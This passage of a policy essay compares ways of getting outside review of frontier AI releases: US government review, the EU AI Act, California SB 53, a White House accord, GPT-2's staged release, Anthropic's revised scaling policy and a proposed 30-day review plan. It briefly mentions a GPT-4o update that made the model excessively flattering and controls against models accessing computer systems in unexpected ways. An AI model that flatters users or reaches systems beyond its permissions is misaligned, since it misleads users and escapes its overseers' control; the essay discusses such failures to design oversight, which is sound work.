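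About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models when De Mooy wrote in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access gives a company an advantage over competitors that have to wait. Without published criteria, an excluded hospital can't show that it should have been chosen, and a developer can't check whether officials favoured their friends.

Larger developers also knew more about the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published. A developer that publishes its weights has particular reason to want the rules before launch, because it can't recall the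 model if officials object afterwards.

Another weakness is that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can then catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra review would take time but would let someone check the NSA's work without publishing the tests.

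On 16 October the NSA and two other agencies released ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include using independent external auditors and starting a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the precautions. The practices address the early stage that the executive order's 30 days do not cover.

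### Whether officials speak for the public

An elected government has a better claim to decide for society than a company does. Voters can remove a president, legislators can question executive officials, and courts can overturn their decisions. The Verasight survey also found that most Americans would let the federal government block a dangerous release.

The strength of that claim for a particular review depends on whether the voters' representatives set its rules and can find out what happened. Congress had passed no law on when the government may hold back a frontier model. In June officials used an export law and an informal request, and agencies then produced a framework after consulting selected companies in private. An NSA official's judgment that a model is too dangerous is an expert opinion from a public employee, but it doesn't show how the public would balance the risk against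 faster repairs or better medicine.

OpenAI seemed to distinguish government review from wider input when Trump signed the order. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who wanted safety rules to come from democratic institutions and "broad stakeholder input". Neither the order nor the published accounts of the framework include a way for a patient, a trade union or a small hospital to give input.

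People in other countries have even less influence over the officials who decide. The Fable directive singled out foreign nationals, who can't vote in American elections. A German hospital that used the model to check its software lost access along with everyone else. American officials have no duty to consider the hospital's interests, and it had nobody in Washington to complain to.

Political control can also weaken the expertise that justifies the review. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April,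 and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's own offices.

Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, because a testing body can gain influence over decisions while losing freedom to report bad news. Without its published reports, outsiders would struggle to notice the change.

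Government review is better understood as verification by a body that may also be able to stop a launch. It gives society a say in the decision to the extent that a legislature has debated the limits on risk, officials apply those limits, and the public can see the results.

### Outside checks without permission

Some laws require or encourage an independent check but let the developer decide whether to release the model. This avoids giving one agency control over every release, and a developer can't lose months because an official fails to reply. However, a developer that receives a bad report may still release the model.

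The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to choose independent outside evaluators to test such models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

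The Commission doesn't approve launches, but it can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that ignores a serious warning therefore takes a legal risk. This works much better for models on a developer's own servers than for published weights.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outsider tested the model, though this might embarrass the company.

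SB 53's penalties are also small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law fully covers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, which would instead have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries, giving them a reason to seek scrutiny. Each developer would still choose its certifier from the approved list, though, and a certifier that wanted customers might be lenient. A weak inspection would then give the developer a stronger defence in court against an injured person. The attorney general would therefore have to check the certifiers'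 work and be ready to remove them.

Illinois's SB 315 likewise relies on outside checks and leaves the release decision with the developer. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems, according to De Mooy.

De Mooy also criticises the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. The measure is convenient because a developer knows it before training starts, but a law that relied on it alone could require an audit of a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. A company can stay just under the threshold, better methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can make a model more dangerous without adding much to the total. She would use computing power to choose which models to examine, then test what they can do.

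### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House presented a new executive order the same day, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

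A task force of senior officials deals with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The Accord had few firm dates until 3 December, when officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do:

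| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

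The Accord's controls on access address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and they could apply before any release. In that respect the Accord is broader than Executive Order 14409, which concerns models about to be shared with partners. The Accord also covers a company such as Meta, which has not signed the EU's code.

But each company hires its own auditor, so the Accord has the same weakness as the EU code and SB 813. According to CNA, the White House statement sets no standard for the auditor's independence and doesn't require the company to publish the findings or delay a launch because of them. The four assessors that OpenAI presented as part of its response to the Accord show how narrow an auditor's task can be.

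The Accord sets no legal penalty for companies that break it, but in June the government found other ways to stop or slow two releases. The prospect of similar action may persuade the signatories to keep their promises. However, they don't know which failures the government would punish, and the public has no published rule by which to judge the companies or the government.

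## Getting outside input without losing too much time

METR's reviews take weeks and a citizens' assembly takes months, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI made a major release decision every few weeks. Outsiders therefore can't do all their work between the end of training and the launch. They can do some of it earlier, by helping to set rules before the model exists, and some later, if the developer releases the model in stages and monitors the effects.

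### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It could turn a few lines of text into a fairly coherent news story, which was new at the time. The company had built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that a model learns in training, and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

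| 2019 | Version OpenAI published | What other groups published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, built to study how to detect it |
| August | 774 million | A copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, by two students |
| September | – | The largest Grover, and a Salesforce model with 1.6 billion parameters |
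| November | 1.5 billion | – |

OpenAI was also practicing for more dangerous models. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* quotes a senior employee who feared that unless developers started changing their publishing habits at that point, they would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important.

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions before the public could use them. Cornell tested whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the model's writing after someone had trained the model further.

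In Cornell's study, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small increase between the last two made the company more inclined to publish the largest version. Middlebury's result was less reassuring, because its researchers were able to adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

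Few outsiders got early access, because OpenAI had to approve each project and every partnership required long legal negotiations. Other researchers had to wait for the public release. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that this was the biggest danger, because researchers couldn't prepare defences against a model they couldn't study. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would shut them out next time.

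By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy called him but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that this model would do little harm but that a habit of caution would matter for later ones. Leahy decided not to publish his copy, which was much weaker than the original anyway.

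The two Brown University students who did publish a copy thought GPT-2 was a poor candidate for delay. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues point out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. One of the students told Shevlane that a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. A team at Google had given both Leahy and the Brown students free computing power, apparently to promote its hardware.

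Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it delayed malicious people's ability to download something like the full model by about four to seven months. Several companies, including Hugging Face and AI21, held back their own large models in the meantime.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model in November. Larger models were public by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete the experiment as a test case. It recommended that developers discuss unpublished work with one another more, since it had largely been unable to learn how far other groups had got. It also suggested vetting partners once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, which would avoid repeated negotiations.

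The absence of known misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2 at any size. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not easily observe the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

### What a stage can't teach

In 2019, each release stage brought a larger model. Developers now more often give the same model to more people at each stage, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In both cases, an early stage helps only if problems appear before the next one begins, while the developer can still act on them.

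Excessive flattery meets these conditions because many users encounter it within days and the developer can restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rare catastrophe doesn't meet them. Suppose one user in a million would use a model for a devastating attack each month. A month's trial with 1,000 partners would have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing this, and probably much less, because the developer chose partners it trusted. If 10 million people then got the model, the developer should expect ten attacks in the first month. The trial would almost certainly pass without an attack whether or not the model was dangerous, so the absence of one is no reason to proceed. The developer has to rely on tests before the first stage to detect such dangers.

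A stage may also end before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, so the company could no longer use anything it learned after that to decide whether to publish them.

A rival's release has much the same effect. Once people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, delay mainly keeps the developer's version from people who would have used it well. But the developer should check that the rival's model is as capable. If OpenAI had rushed out its largest model because of Leahy's announcement, it would have been responding to a much weaker copy.

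### Rules agreed before there is a model

Outsiders can spend a year debating how well a filter against misuse has to work, and the debate doesn't have to delay any launch. Once they agree on a figure, the developer's team can compare a test result with it in an afternoon.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, universities and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds for dangerous AI abilities. They object that Google alone set its threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, judged whether a model had crossed it and decided how to respond. They point out that food and drug companies are not the only judges of their products' safety. They also want each threshold to include a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

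A threshold is useful only if it still applies when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a relevant example, although the company wrote the policy itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

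Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays the interview, reports that the board approved the policy change unanimously and that Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

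Critics objected that people had relied on the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, defends the change and points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, even its main commitments, if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself. A critic replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had explicitly said more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the old policy with prompting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

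Anthropic's reasoning is a serious objection to stopping alone regardless of what rivals do, but a much weaker reason for letting the company alone decide when a promise lapses. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had already revised the policy at least three times since September 2023. Version 3.0 gives outsiders a role in checking Anthropic's claims, with a section on how external reviewers are chosen, when they review and what they can access. But it also removed the clearest rule outsiders could have held the company to.

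A better rule would account for competitors from the start. It could require a pause unless an outside body confirmed that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model. The developer could also promise that changes to the rule would take effect only after ninety days and would not apply to a model already in testing. These terms would not delay an ordinary launch. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge under them, but its critics would have had three months to argue against the change first.

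### A record of who decided

Rules can't foresee every danger, so someone still has to use judgement. The October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues is meant to make that judgement traceable without slowing it much. A named person, not a committee, would own each consequential decision. Before acting on it, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Afterwards it would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary that named the owner but not the challengers, so that a junior employee could object safely.

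The company would also have to show that somebody can stop a release or a test. If nobody has ever used this power, the company should rehearse it while outsiders watch, or admit that the power has been neither used nor rehearsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. They don't treat a high number of stops as a sign of good control, because it may mean that earlier checks are failing.

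Finally, the company would publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs for a review whose contents the team fixed beforehand. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 50 days and its only review team needs 75 days for each. Over 300 days the developer finishes six models and the team reviews four. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved questions that a company carries into its next model. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building. A quick review can be excellent or careless, so the company should also state in advance which checks it must complete before the next step.

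The evidence for all this is indirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, and found that almost all had begun as a single rule. They also describe failures. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and Credit Suisse collapsed although its supervisor had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years. They concede that no theory they cite establishes that their measures would work. Three of the researchers also develop tools for reviewing decisions. Nobody has yet compared developers that keep such records with developers that don't.

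The idea is worth trying mainly because it would take little time and effort and would fill gaps in what is recorded now. For the GPT-4o update, a record would have shown who overrode the testers' unease. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, requiring someone to close the record with their name and a reason might have made it harder to leave what staff saw in May unexplained, though publishing the time allowed for checks would not by itself have exposed the early signs.

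### Thirty days for a major release

A hypothetical developer wants to sell access to a new model that is good at finding security flaws. Outsiders have already helped set the limit on harmful requests that get past the filter, which is 5 in 100 if anyone can buy access and 20 in 100 if only vetted customers can. The developer has vetted its testers and signed contracts with them. A release panel of a few members from an outside board has followed the model since early training. On day 1, the developer stops changing the model, names the owner of the decision and sends each group its questions.

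| Days | Outsiders | Question | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | Testers | What attacks can the model carry out, and how well does the filter work? | The model with and without safeguards, its written reasoning, and the developer's results |
| 1–16 | Embedded evaluators | Did staff run the tests they describe, and has the model misbehaved in internal use? | Test records, incident reports and private interviews |
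| 1–16 | A government agency | Does the model endanger systems whose weaknesses are secret? | The model and the developer's cyber results |
| 5–12 | Hospitals, utilities and patients' groups | What would an attack do to them, and how long do repairs take? | A plain description of the model's abilities, without unrepaired flaws |
| 17–20 | The release panel | Do the findings respect the agreed limits, and who should get access first? | All written findings, and the confidential evidence behind them |

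The groups work at the same time and write their findings separately. Testers report a serious defect immediately, so the developer can start fixing it.

Anyone listed in the table may object until day 20. An objection must describe the defect, the evidence and what would resolve it. By day 24 the decision owner must respond in writing by agreeing to repair the defect, agreeing to narrow the release, or rejecting the objection with her evidence. The objector has two days to reply. If the dispute concerns an agreed limit, the launch waits until the panel is satisfied. On other matters she may overrule the objection, but the developer then publishes a summary of it with her name and reasons. She decides on day 28, and the launch follows on day 30.

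Suppose the testers find on day 8 that 20 in 100 harmful requests get past the filter. The developer improves it, and by day 16 the figure is 7. That is still too many for general sale but well within the limit for vetted customers. The hospitals have said they need two months for repairs. So the owner launches on day 30 as planned, but only to vetted customers, with hospitals among the first, and postpones general sale until the repairs are done and the filter meets the stricter limit.

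If a serious problem emerges on day 29, a reviewer should be able to impose a short emergency stop of, say, five days. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that only an independent body should extend the stop. This prevents one reviewer from blocking the launch indefinitely.

A 30-day outside review delays the release by only six days if the developer needs the other 24 anyway to finish its own tests and prepare its servers. Six days was the break-even point in the earlier calculation of when waiting is worthwhile. A plan to publish the weights would justify a longer review and a requirement for the panel's explicit consent. Some questions can't be answered in a month. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or even years, so researchers who study emotional dependence, for example, should begin with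 the previous model and continue after the launch.

### A shorter route for minor updates

Most updates don't need thirty days. For a minor one, the developer could repeat its automated tests, ask two outside testers to spend two days talking to the model, and then give the update to 1% of users for three days while keeping the old version ready. This takes about a week and suits only changes the developer can reverse.

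The product team wants to ship its update, so it shouldn't decide whether the update is minor. It can propose in writing that the update be treated as minor, and an embedded evaluator then has two working days to object. If the evaluator objects, a member of the release panel decides by the end of the next day. Otherwise the update takes the short route, so it isn't delayed if the evaluator doesn't reply.

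The panel should publish the criteria for a minor update beforehand. An update would not count as minor if it gave the model new tools, weakened a safeguard or introduced a new kind of reward in training. The GPT-4o update would not have counted as minor because it introduced a training reward based on users' ratings.

The evaluator should also compare each update with the last model that went through the full review. Suppose a rise of more than 5 points on a test of dangerous abilities requires a full review, and each update adds 2. The third update would be 6 points above the last fully reviewed model, so it would have to take the thirty-day route. If the evaluator compared each update only with the version before it, none of them would require a full review.
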